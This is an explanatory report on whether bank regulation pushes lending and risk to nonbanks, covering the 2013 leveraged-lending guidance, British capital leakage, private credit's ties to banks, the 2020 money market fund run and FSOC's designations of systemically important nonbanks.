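Weak banks might differ from strong ones in other ways, so Irani and colleagues also studied banks that fell short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company lending. These shortfalls came from unexpected features of the US version of the Basel III capital rules. Those banks sold loans too, and nonbanks bought them. This is clearer evidence that lending moved than the conduits of the previous decade provide, because the banks gave no guarantees and the buyers were independent firms.

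A smaller case involves the conduits' successors. From 2011, new accounting rules made US banks put more than $600 billion of assets from such vehicles, mostly credit card balances and similar consumer debts, back on their books and include them when calculating their required capital. Banks became stricter about personal loans, and Tang (2018) found that LendingClub, a website that matched borrowers with investors, expanded more in counties where more banks had to take back assets. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) reports that the change raised loan applications to such websites by 25% in number and 39% in value, which came to only about $1.10 of extra applications per resident.

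### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 banks received guidance on these loans from three US agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance was meant to curb risky lending, but it was not a law, and at first most banks carried on as before. Banks cut back after the agencies published answers to common questions about the guidance in November 2014.

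Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the cuts came mainly from large banks under close supervision, which suggests that supervision affected how banks responded to the guidance. ("Macroprudential" policy aims to protect the whole financial system instead of single firms.) Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks such as hedge funds, private equity funds and mutual funds. By 2017, according to Seru, four nonbank firms (Jefferies, KKR, Macquarie and Nomura) together had more than 10% of the market. New leveraged loans reached a record $1.03 trillion that year, over 40% more than in 2013. The guidance didn't shrink the market, although the market might have grown faster without it.

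Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. They found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the loans they were now making. If so, part of the risk would have returned to the banks. They conclude that the guidance reduced banks' own leveraged lending, but that it is less clear whether it made the financial system safer.

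In *Non-bank lending and firm performance*, Biswas, Ozkan and Yin (2025) compared US companies that took out syndicated loans between 1997 and 2016. Over the next three years, companies whose main lender was a nonbank earned 1.1% less a year before interest, tax and depreciation than similar companies that borrowed from banks. Their profits and share prices were also more volatile, and they spent more on buying other companies. The gap was wider for companies that borrowed only from nonbanks that year than for those that also had a bank monitoring them. Biswas and colleagues think nonbanks monitored their borrowers less, which left managers freer to take risks.

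Companies that borrow from nonbanks tend to be weaker already, and matching them with bank borrowers on size and profits can't remove unrecorded differences. So Biswas and colleagues used the guidance as an experiment, splitting the US states by how strict their bank regulators were. After November 2014, banks in the strict states made fewer leveraged loans while nonbanks did not cut back, and borrowers there became less profitable and took more risk. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some of those companies may have suffered because they could borrow less in total, which would lower profits even if nonbanks monitored perfectly.

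Nonbanks could choose borrowers as carefully as banks do and still have borrowers that perform worse, if they monitor them less after lending. A bank that sees a customer's accounts every month and expects to renew the loan has more reason to keep watching than a fund that can sell its part. Weaker monitoring does not resolve the whole disagreement, because Biswas and colleagues also find that nonbank loans were less likely to include financial covenants, which are conditions, such as a ceiling on the company's debt, that let a lender step in early. Chernenko and colleagues (2022), who studied medium-sized companies, also found that nonbank and bank borrowers performed about equally well once they allowed for the companies' characteristics. Biswas and colleagues suggest that their results differ because their own sample consists mainly of large public companies. Weaker monitoring is plausible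 for large leveraged loans but has not been shown for nonbanks in general.

### How much leaked in Britain

None of these studies directly measures what fraction of the lost bank lending came back. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) came much closer because it draws on an unusual British policy. Before the crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank supervisor, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%, and changed it over time.

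If the FSA had raised a bank's minimum capital requirement because its loans were going bad, a later fall in lending would prove little about the effect of the requirement. Aiyar and colleagues argue that the FSA mostly looked at a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, not its latest financial results. They also allowed for changes in demand by tracking employment in the industries each bank lent to.

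Some lending moved to the British branches of foreign banks, which the FSA's capital minimums did not cover. A branch is part of the foreign bank and followed the capital rules of its home country, usually a flat 8%, while a subsidiary is a separate British company and had to meet the FSA's minimum. Of the 277 banks in the data, 173 were branches. When the FSA raised the minimums, the banks it regulated lent less, but the branches that competed with them lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

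This third is the best available figure for how much lending reappears, but it has limits. The branches were ordinary banks supervised abroad, so the lending moved from one supervised bank to another. London also had an exceptional number of these branches ready to lend, which probably made the leak larger than it would be in a country with few foreign banks. But the figure covers only the branches. Companies could also have sold bonds or borrowed from abroad, so the total leak might have been larger than a third.

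### What nonbanks could not take over

In the US mortgage market, nonbanks have replaced banks much less where lenders have to keep the loans they make. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy only "conforming" loans, which must be under a size limit. Few investors have wanted to buy larger "jumbo" loans since 2008, so lenders usually have to keep them. Buchak and colleagues (2022) found that nonbanks' share of the conforming market rose by 30 percentage points between 2008 and 2017. Their share of the jumbo market rose very little, and banks kept around 80% or more of it.

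The banks' share jumps by about 30 percentage points exactly at the size limit above which loans count as jumbo. Jumbo borrowers are richer, but if richer people simply preferred banks, the share should rise gradually with the size of the loan. A borrower just above the limit is much like one just below it, except that the lender can't easily sell the loan. Banks with plenty of capital also gain share at the limit relative to banks with less, even though the same rules apply to both. This suggests that a mortgage company without deposits can't afford to hold loans for decades, however light its rules are.

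Nonbanks also took on some kinds of company lending much more than others. In the loan register that Irani and colleagues used, when a bank sold its part of a term loan, the buyer was a nonbank about two-thirds of the time. For credit lines, which are promises to lend whenever the borrower asks, about 92% of the sales were to other banks. A lender that might have to provide cash at short notice needs deposits or access to a central bank, and funds rarely have either. So the third premise of the migration argument, that others can carry on the activity, held for loans that were easy to sell but mostly failed for loans that a lender had to keep or promise in advance.

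Banks can also respond to tighter rules by selling more of the loans they make instead of keeping them. When the 2022 model raises the capital requirement to 9%, banks keep 88% fewer new mortgages, but their total mortgage lending falls by only 25% because they sell most of the loans they used to keep. Nonbanks take up some of the rest, and overall mortgage lending falls by 10%. These are predictions from a model, and nobody has observed such a change. They suggest, though, that a loan leaving a bank's books does not always mean a customer has gone to a nonbank. Buchak and colleagues add that the same requirement would reduce lending more in Britain, where banks have no comparable market in which to sell mortgages.

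Rules are also only one of several reasons nonbanks have grown, and their importance varies by market. In student loans, the US government charges every borrower the same rate whatever the risk. According to Seru, the online lender SoFi grew by offering lower rates to graduates with good jobs, while banks faced pressure to lend broadly wherever they had branches. SoFi's business came largely from a government programme, so most of it cannot have moved from banks.

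### From lost lending to total risk

Whether a rule makes the system safer depends on how much activity reappears elsewhere and on how risky it is there. As an illustration, count one unit of activity inside a bank as one unit of risk. A rule removes x units from banks. A share L of them reappears at other lenders, where each unit is r times as risky. Risk at banks falls by x, and risk elsewhere rises by x × L × r, so:

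change in total risk = −x(1 − L × r)

If x is 100, L is one-third (the British leak), and r is 1.5 (an invented value), about 33 units reappear elsewhere and carry 50 units of risk. Risk at the banks falls by 100, but total risk falls by only 50.

| Share that reappears (L) | Risk per unit compared with a bank (r) | Change in total risk when x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | −67 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | −50 |
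| 1/3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +50 |

The rule backfires only if L × r is greater than 1. With a leak of one-third, the other lenders would have to be more than three times as risky as the banks. If all the activity moves, they need only be slightly riskier. The formula leaves out any improvement in the lending that stays with banks, so it can make a rule look worse than it is. It also adds up risks as if they were separate, although they are connected in a run.

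The 60% from the mortgage study is a share of nonbank growth, while L is a share of the lending that banks gave up, so the 60% can't be used as L in this formula. Suppose rules make banks give up 100 loans. Nonbanks take over 30 of these and also make 20 new loans because of better software. Rules then account for 30 of the 50 loans nonbanks gained, or 60%, but L is 30%. If nonbanks had instead taken over 90 loans and gained another 60 through software, rules would still account for 60% of their growth, but L would be 90%.

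Evidence on r is more limited and mixed. In the mortgage data, Buchak and colleagues found that borrowers from nonbanks defaulted only about 0.02 percentage points more often within two years than similar borrowers from banks. That puts r close to 1 for defaults, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cover defaults on conforming loans whoever made them. Buchak and colleagues warn against assuming that the shift did harm. Nonbanks don't lend out insured deposits, which may help keep banks stable, but they depend heavily on government-backed buyers.

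The result was worse for company loans in 2008. Irani and colleagues found that loans with more nonbank money were less likely to be renewed in the crisis, and that the borrowers did not make up the loss with other syndicated loans. Prices of these loans also fell further. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher before the crisis accounted for about 19% of the average price fall during 2008. The damage was greatest where the lenders were broker-dealers or hedge funds, whose own funding could disappear quickly. Nonbanks with steadier funding bought loans while others were selling, but not enough to stop the fall. So r differs between types of nonbank, and a regulator would want to know which types had taken over the loans.

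### The regulators withdraw the guidance

On December 5, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged-lending guidance. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already found that the guidance counted as a rule that the agencies should have submitted to Congress but never did. In February 2018 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, agreed that it was "nonbinding", according to a memo from the House Financial Services Committee (2019). Examiners reportedly kept enforcing it anyway, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025).

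In a joint statement, the OCC (2025) and the FDIC called the leveraged lending guidance they had issued with the Federal Reserve in 2013 "overly restrictive". They said it had caused banks to lose a lot of market share to nonbanks, "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter". They also criticised it for covering some loans to financially strong companies. Banks may now decide for themselves what counts as a leveraged loan, but must follow general principles of sound lending. The Federal Reserve did not join the statement.

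The two agencies agree with Kim and colleagues that lending moved out of the banks. But their statement contains no figures, and a loss of market share does not show that a rule failed. Banks could have lost the same share if most of the loans had never been made, or if funds with patient investors had taken them over, and in either case the system might have been safer. The only remedy within the agencies' power was to relax the guidance for banks. They could not extend it to the hedge funds and private equity firms that had taken the business.

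## Did the risk come back to banks and governments?

Some of the risk that left the banks has come back. In March 2020 the US government had to support money market funds for the second time in twelve years, and banks now lend large sums to the firms that took business from them. Banks' known losses from private credit were modest as of the end of 2026, but private credit has not yet been through a long recession at its present size. Regulators also lack the data to work out how much of a large loss would reach the banks.

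### The size of the sector

The $256.8 trillion of nonbank assets mentioned in the first section is the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) count for 2024, the newest it had published as of late November 2026. The total grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as bank assets, according to the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025).

Part of that growth was unrelated to lending. Equity funds, which buy shares, grew by 22.4%, and higher share prices accounted for more than 85% of their growth.

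The narrower figure of $76.3 trillion matters more because it covers firms and funds that supply credit and share banks' weaknesses, such as short-term borrowing, heavy debt, or promising quick withdrawals while holding assets that are slow to sell. Funds vulnerable to investor runs make up about three-quarters of it. The narrow measure may still overstate the danger, since the FSB ignores safeguards such as withdrawal limits when it decides what to include. The measure leaves out most private credit funds because their investors usually can't withdraw at short notice.

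### How losses get back to the banks

Risk returns to banks most directly through their loans to private credit funds. Suppose a fund holds $100 of loans to companies. Its investors put in $35, and it borrowed the other $65 from a bank, which has first claim on whatever the companies repay.

| Loss on the company loans | Bank's loss if it had lent the 100 itself | Bank's loss if it lent 65 to the fund |
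|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 |

The fund's investors absorb ordinary losses, so the bank that lends to the fund loses money only in a disaster. A cushion of 35% is realistic, since the FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) gives 30% to 40% as usual for one common type of bank loan to these funds.

The bank can hold less capital because of this protection. If it lent the 100 itself, it would need 8 under the 8% rule. If it sets up its loan to the fund as the safest slice of a securitisation, US rules can let it count only 20% of the 65, so it needs about 1. The FSB cites research by Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2026) on why US banks can earn more from lending to funds than from lending directly to the same kind of company. The main reasons they found include lower capital requirements, few defaults and lower running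 costs.

So a rule that seems to push banks out of company lending may only move them one step back from it. Viral Acharya, one of the economists who studied the conduits, makes this argument with Cetorelli and Tuckman in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (2024). (NBFIs are nonbank financial intermediaries.) They argue that it is misleading to treat banks and nonbanks as rivals or as parallel systems. Nonbanks depend on banks for everyday funding and for cash in emergencies, so they think risk has changed form more than it has moved. They also found that the share prices of banks and nonbanks tend to move together, even after allowing for the market as a whole. That fits their argument, although exposure to the same economy could explain some of it.

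The rating agency Moody's estimated that US banks had about $1.2 trillion in outstanding loans to nonbanks in mid-2025. That was roughly 10% of all bank loans, up from less than 4% a decade earlier. Part of the recent rise came from banks relabelling old loans after reporting rules changed. The total also includes loans to mortgage companies, hedge funds and many others.

Lending to private credit funds is a much smaller part of this. National authorities told the FSB about roughly $220 billion in loans and unused credit lines, less than 0.5% of bank assets in the jurisdictions that could identify such lending. Estimates from commercial data range from about $270 billion to $500 billion. Even $500 billion would not threaten the banking system by itself, but a few banks do much of the lending. Five banks account for 63% of the money that banks have committed to business development companies,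 which are US funds that lend to small and medium-sized firms.

Banks' credit lines could matter more than the loans they have already made. About half of the companies that borrow from private credit funds also deal with a bank, usually through a credit line. This fits the loan register described earlier, in which nonbanks took over term loans but left nearly all the credit lines to banks. In a downturn, companies and funds would draw on their credit lines at the same time, and banks would have to find the cash for both.

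Banks also pay private credit funds to take on some of their risk. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans but pays investors to cover some of the losses, which reduces the capital it must hold. Some funds borrow part of the money they put up, usually from a different bank. For example, a fund might put up $8 million to cover losses at Bank A, including $3 million borrowed from Bank B. If the losses reach $8 million, Bank A gets its money, but the fund may have nothing left to repay Bank B. The FSB warns of "circles of risks" when the bank that lends to the fund is also the bank the fund protects.

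A bank can lose money when a fund gets into trouble, even if it has lent the fund nothing. A fund that needs cash sells what it can, which lowers the price for everyone who holds the same asset. If the bank with 8 of capital owns 50 of a bond and forced sales reduce the price by 4%, it loses 2, a quarter of its capital. In a milder case in 2026, hedge funds that were reducing their debts contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs, though the effect on other markets was limited, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

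### The second rescue of money market funds

After the run of 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to make money market funds less fragile. From October 2016, funds that bought company debt and served institutions could no longer promise a fixed $1.00 a share. The rules also let a fund charge investors a fee of up to 2%, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. Around the time the rules took effect, investors moved about $1 trillion from funds that held company debt to funds that held only government debt, so the reform shrank the part of the industry most exposed to runs.

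It didn't stop the next run. In two weeks of March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion from the institutional funds that held company debt. That was 30% of the funds' assets, a larger share than in 2008, according to *Overview of Recent Events and Potential Reform Options for Money Market Funds* (2020) by the President's Working Group, a committee of senior US financial officials. Government-only funds took in hundreds of billions of dollars.

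The 30% threshold seems to have made the run worse. If a fund is at 35% and falling, an investor who waits may be unable to withdraw, so they have reason to leave while the fund is still above 30%. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that investors withdrew faster from funds closer to the threshold. No fund stopped withdrawals, and in 2023 the Commission abolished the link between the threshold and the power to stop them.

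On March 18 the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend banks money to buy assets from the funds, much as it had in 2008. The loans reached a little over $50 billion, and the Treasury set aside $10 billion to cover any losses. Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon also bought assets from funds they ran, as sponsors had done in 2007. Hedge funds, mutual funds and foreign central banks were also selling US government bonds to raise cash. The market for those bonds stopped working normally and recovered only after the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them in about five weeks.

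The pandemic would have strained any financial system, and governments rescued ordinary companies too. Banks did better than the funds. Companies drew heavily on their credit lines that month, and the banks paid out without new capital from the state, though they also benefited from the general support. The capital rules that had pushed some lending out of the banks probably helped them do this. But the public had again protected investors in money market funds who had accepted the risk of loss. The fifth premise of the migration argument, that harm outside the perimeter still reaches the public, therefore held in this case.

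### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

The FSB counts only privately negotiated loans to medium-sized companies as private credit. These loans totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with about half or more in the United States. The FSB lists changes in bank regulation as one cause of private credit's growth, along with low interest rates, the spread of private equity and borrowers' desire for quick and flexible loans, but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

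Two bankruptcies in September 2025 drew attention to this kind of lending. First Brands made car parts, and Tricolor sold used cars and lent money to the buyers. Both had debts that their lenders did not fully know about, partly because they had borrowed in ways that did not appear on their balance sheets. Fraud also seems to have played a part. In some of the failures that autumn, banks had lent to the company, to private credit funds that had also lent to it, and to other investors with money at stake. The failed firms' creditors came from 11 countries or territories.

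Several lenders reported losses, but markets recovered quickly. The failures are weak evidence against private credit in particular, because the companies had also borrowed from banks and other lenders. The FSB concludes that careless lending had spread across company credit as a whole.

In early 2026, investors tried to withdraw money from some of the funds, mostly "semi-liquid" ones. These let wealthy individuals and small savers withdraw every few months, often up to a combined 5% of the fund per quarter. Investors in a $33 billion fund run by Cliffwater asked for 14% of it back, according to a Bloomberg report that the FSB cites. BlackRock and Morgan Stanley limited withdrawals from some of their funds.

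The limits kept the funds from having to sell loans in a hurry, but they may also have led more people to ask for their money. If investors ask to withdraw 14% of a fund and it pays out 5%, each receives about 36 cents per dollar requested, so someone who needs $5,000 would have to ask for $14,000. Managers often value the loans only once a quarter, and an out-of-date value gives investors the same reason to leave early as a money market fund's fixed price does.

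Later in the year, HSBC reported an unexpected $400 million loss linked to the collapse of Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, according to The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks growing private credit ties*. In October the Financial Times reported that British regulators were investigating Barclays' handling of private credit loans after an internal complaint, according to Central Banking's *BoE probes Barclays’ handling of private credit loans* (2026).

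None of this had become a wider crisis by the end of November 2026. The Bank of England judged that the weaknesses it had identified in private credit and other risky lending remained, and that some weaknesses of this kind had made market swings larger. But it found that trouble had mostly not spread between markets and that the British financial system had coped. The Bank was more worried about AI companies, whose borrowing has become complex, circular and hard to follow. Private credit is also exposed to AI-related companies, which accounted for 34% of its deals in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years, according to OECD figures that the FSB cites. In the euro area, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that rising debt and withdrawals could expose weaknesses in investment funds.

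### Why locked-up money may be safer

Many people in finance think the danger is small. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, warned after the 2025 failures that more "cockroaches" would appear, but later wrote that private credit "probably does not present a systemic risk", according to mallowstreet's *FSB warns of 'difficult to detect' risks in private credit*.

There is a good argument for Dimon's view. Most private credit funds are closed-end, so investors commit their money for the life of the fund and can't start a run. The funds also tend to have much less debt than banks. US law allows a business development company to borrow at most $2 for every $1 its investors put in, so they supply at least a third of the money, compared with 8% for the owners of the bank in the first section. If a loan is less risky in such a fund than in a bank, r is below 1 in the previous section's formula,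 and moving the loan makes the system safer.

The record so far is mildly encouraging. Private credit lending held steady during the pandemic, when companies sold far fewer risky bonds and leveraged loans. But government support kept many borrowers in business, so 2020 was a weak test of the loans themselves.

Those loans are riskier than average. The typical borrower owes five to six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with about four times for leveraged loans. In one study, about 1% of the loans were in outright default, or about 5% counting those where the lender had eased the terms to rescue the borrower. About 12% let the borrower add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Locking up investors' money determines who bears the losses on such loans but does not prevent them, and pension funds and insurers would bear many of them.

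Private credit funds are also making it easier for investors to withdraw their money. In the euro area, about a fifth of the funds are open-ended, and three-quarters of those allow withdrawals monthly or more often. In the US, individual investors' share of private credit rose from almost nothing to about 13% in ten years. If managers keep offering easier withdrawals to attract small savers, private credit will start to resemble the businesses counted in the narrow measure, and the best argument for its safety, that investors' money is locked up, will weaken.

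### What the regulators can't see

When the FSB announced its 2025 report, it cited "severe limitations" in the official data on private credit. Countries have no common definition of private credit, and their reporting forms often have no category for it. When the FSB asked authorities for estimates, they could identify only about $0.5 trillion, a third or less of the usual commercial figures. The United States, which has by far the largest market, was not among the eight authorities that broke their estimates down by type of firm. The private credit report five months later included American data, and its total was in line with the commercial estimates, so the size of the market is now fairly clear.

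The links between firms are much less clear. In the EU, funds report individual details of only their five largest holdings, often without a standard code that would identify the borrower. When they own a stake in another fund, they don't have to report what that fund holds. Officials therefore can't add up what one company owes to several lenders. US authorities have a breakdown of bank lending to the funds by type of loan, but data-sharing restrictions kept it out of the FSB's comparison. Such restrictions also hamper attempts to deal with the threats that hedge funds pose to government bond markets, according to *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026).

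These gaps leave the dispute unsettled because both sides can accept every published total. For example, a bank would report 30 in loans to nonbanks and companies in either of two cases. In the first, it lent 10 to each of three funds whose borrowers have nothing in common. One company's failure would damage at most one of the bank's loans, and the fund's investors would take the first loss. In the second, the bank lent 10 to a company, 10 to a fund that lent to the same company, and 10 to an insurer that invested in the fund. That company's failure could damage all three loans. Lenders to the companies that failed in 2025 discovered some of these connections only after the bankruptcies.

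The Bank of England is trying to fill part of the gap by asking firms directly. On June 19, 2026 it sent them a scenario for a five-year global recession, described in its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). In the scenario, share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). The exercise examines how banks and funds would react and whether their combined reactions would make things worse, while an ordinary stress test checks whether each bank would survive. For example, if every fund plans to draw on its bank and every bank plans to cut back its lending, some of those plans must fail.

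The 46 firms that agreed to take part in the Bank of England's stress test include Apollo, Blackstone and Carlyle, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* points out that the Bank doesn't regulate private equity or private credit funds and could not compel any of them to join. Funds with something to hide could therefore decline. The final report is due in early 2027.

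## What happened when regulators named individual firms as systemically important?

US regulators designated four nonbank companies as systemically important in 2013 and 2014, and all four had lost that designation by October 2018. GE Capital shrank, MetLife won a lawsuit, and the regulators released AIG and Prudential after a new administration took office. No nonbank company has held the designation since. Banks, by contrast, automatically face stricter rules above a size threshold, which Congress raised fivefold in 2018.

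### The power in section 113

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), whose ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight financial agencies and an insurance expert appointed by the president. Section 113 lets the council designate an individual nonbank financial company, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. A designation needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury Secretary's, which gives the secretary a veto.

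FSOC can designate a company on either of two grounds:

1. "Material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States.
2. The company could pose the same threat simply because of what it does, how large or concentrated its business is, or how closely it is tied to other firms.

FSOC used the first ground for GE Capital and MetLife. It must also weigh ten factors, including how much the company borrows and how much of that is short-term. A company is eligible only if finance accounts for at least 85% of its revenue or at least 85% of its assets.

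Once FSOC names a company, the Federal Reserve must set rules for its capital, liquidity and risk management. The company must also write a plan for how it could fail in an orderly way. FSOC reviews each designation every year, and removing one takes the same two-thirds vote as making it. A company can sue within 30 days, but the court may decide only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious".

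Naming individual firms as systemically important was a compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Congress could instead have applied bank-like rules to every firm of a certain size or type.

### Four companies join the list and leave it

| Company | Main business | Named | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
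| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after the company shrank |
| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

AIG was the obvious first choice because the government had rescued it in 2008. FSOC designated it systemically important on July 8, 2013 and removed the designation on September 29, 2017. FSOC published its reasons for the removal but blacked out much of the data behind them. The Congressional Research Service found the remaining evidence less clear than in GE Capital's case.

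GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, joined the list on the same day as AIG. The vote was nine to none, with the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recused (FSOC 2013). GE Capital lent to 57 million American consumers and was the country's largest issuer of commercial paper, with $43 billion outstanding, much of it held by money market funds. FSOC feared that trouble at GE Capital would push some of these funds below a dollar a share and frighten investors out of the others, repeating the run on the Reserve Primary Fund.

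From early 2015, GE Capital's managers met regulators to discuss how their plans might reduce the risk. The company sold $272 billion of assets, cut short-term funding by 86%, spun off its consumer finance business (Morgan Lewis, 2016) and transferred its last US deposits to Goldman Sachs. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) gives these changes as the grounds for its vote on June 28, 2016 to rescind the company's designation. Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, said the decision proved that designation was a "two-way process", according to Lofchie in *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*.

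GE Capital's chief executive, Keith Sherin, described a plan to "shrink the company and reduce our risk profile", according to American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label*. GE Capital's designation as a systemically important financial institution (SIFI) was probably one of several reasons for the plan. Investors had also been wary of GE's finance arm since 2008, when it needed government guarantees to borrow.

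Prudential's case is much less clear. Its total assets grew between September 2013, when FSOC decided that the company's distress could threaten the financial system, and October 2018, when FSOC decided that it no longer could. A company can grow and still become less dangerous, for example by relying less on short-term borrowing. But according to the Congressional Research Service, much of the evidence in FSOC's 66-page explanation either weighed against its 2018 decision or was blacked out.

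MetLife learned in July 2013 that FSOC was considering it for designation. Its representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. On December 18, 2014, FSOC voted nine to one to designate the company as systemically important, with the council's insurance expert casting the only vote against. MetLife sued, arguing that designation would cost it billions of dollars and force it to raise prices and leave some markets.

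None of the three insurers ever operated under final Federal Reserve standards. The Congressional Research Service writes that the standards never became final for any of the four companies, although the judge in MetLife's case cited a July 2015 set for GE Capital. The four cases therefore mainly show how companies react to being named and to the prospect of stricter rules, and provide little evidence of how well such rules would have worked.

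### The MetLife ruling

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) cancelled MetLife's designation on March 30, 2016. She agreed with FSOC that MetLife was eligible, even though more than a quarter of its revenue came from abroad, but she objected to how FSOC had reached its decision.

In guidance published in 2012, FSOC said it would treat heavy borrowing, short-term funding and light regulation as signs that a company was vulnerable to distress. When it assessed MetLife, FSOC assumed the company was in distress and considered only the consequences. An agency may change its policy if it explains why, but FSOC insisted that it had made no change.

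The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as a disruption severe enough to significantly damage the economy. Collyer held that FSOC had never shown how MetLife's distress would do such damage, because it had counted others' exposure to MetLife without estimating what they would actually lose. Suppose a bank lends an insurer $10 billion and takes $9 billion of bonds from it as security. The bank's exposure is $10 billion, but if the insurer fails and the bonds keep their value, the bank loses only $1 billion. FSOC used the full exposure and refused to subtract $48.7 billion of security. It argued that lenders would sell the security in a crisis and push down prices for everyone who held similar assets. That is a real danger, but FSOC did not estimate its size either.

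Collyer also ruled that FSOC should have considered the cost to MetLife. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore costs when deciding whether to regulate power plants. FSOC had never answered MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new costs might make the company more likely to fail.

This did not mean that MetLife was safe, and FSOC could have tried to designate it again with estimates of losses and costs. The government appealed instead, and Lew complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted", according to JD Supra (2016). The first Trump administration later dropped the appeal, so the ruling stood as a warning to future councils.

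### Three versions of the guidance and a fourth in draft

FSOC replaced its 2012 guidance in December 2019, more than a year after the last company left the list. It has since reversed its approach with each change of government.

| Guidance | Try rules on activities first? | Weigh costs against benefits? | Assess how likely distress is? | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | No | Yes, as the court read it | "Significant damage" to the economy |
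| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy |
| March 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |

FSOC's 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would have the council first look across markets for risky products and practices. If it found a risk, it would ask the agency already responsible to act, and could request a written reply by a set date. FSOC would consider naming a company only if this failed, and would then have to find that the benefits justified the costs, including costs to economic growth. Before any designation, it would tell the company or its regulators how to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. GE Capital took almost three years to get off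 the list, but a company that made similar changes in time under the new process would not be designated at all.

FSOC had not finalized the proposal by its July 2026 meeting, where members heard a summary of the public comments (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). The published account of the next meeting, on September 29, lists votes only on the budget and earlier minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

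These reversals have had less effect in practice than a reader of the documents would expect. The 2023 guidance removed most of the hurdles to designation, but the Biden administration designated no companies in its remaining 14 months. There is no public record of FSOC even starting to consider a company for designation since 2014.

CIGFO, a joint council of the inspectors general of most FSOC member agencies, examined the designation process from December 2019 to July 2024. It reported in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that FSOC's committee on designations never met in that period, though its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that the committee had nothing to discuss because no company had been selected. Two other committees met regularly to watch for risks, and the member agencies told the auditors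 that this was enough.

The auditors suggested changing the charter so that the committee would have to meet only when a company is under close review. They reached no conclusion on whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because FSOC was about to replace it. Their report confirms that nobody was using the power to designate companies, but it doesn't establish whether any company should have been designated.

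### Naming banks by size

For banks, Congress set a size threshold instead of asking a council to vote. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, any bank holding company with at least $50 billion of assets automatically faced stricter rules, such as regular stress tests and a requirement to plan for its own failure. A threshold like this also makes individual firms identifiable, since anyone with a list of banks and their assets can work out which ones are covered.

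Congress expected some banks to try to escape the stricter rules by getting rid of their holding companies, the parent companies that own them. The act therefore kept large banks that had accepted government capital in the crisis under those rules even if they dropped their holding companies. The provision is known as "Hotel California", after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. It did not cover the owners of savings banks, including some large insurers. These owners could avoid the rules by giving up their banks. A bank could also appeal to FSOC, as Zions did successfully in 2018.

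In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the old threshold covered ordinary regional lenders whose failure would not endanger anyone else. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it chose lighter rules for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

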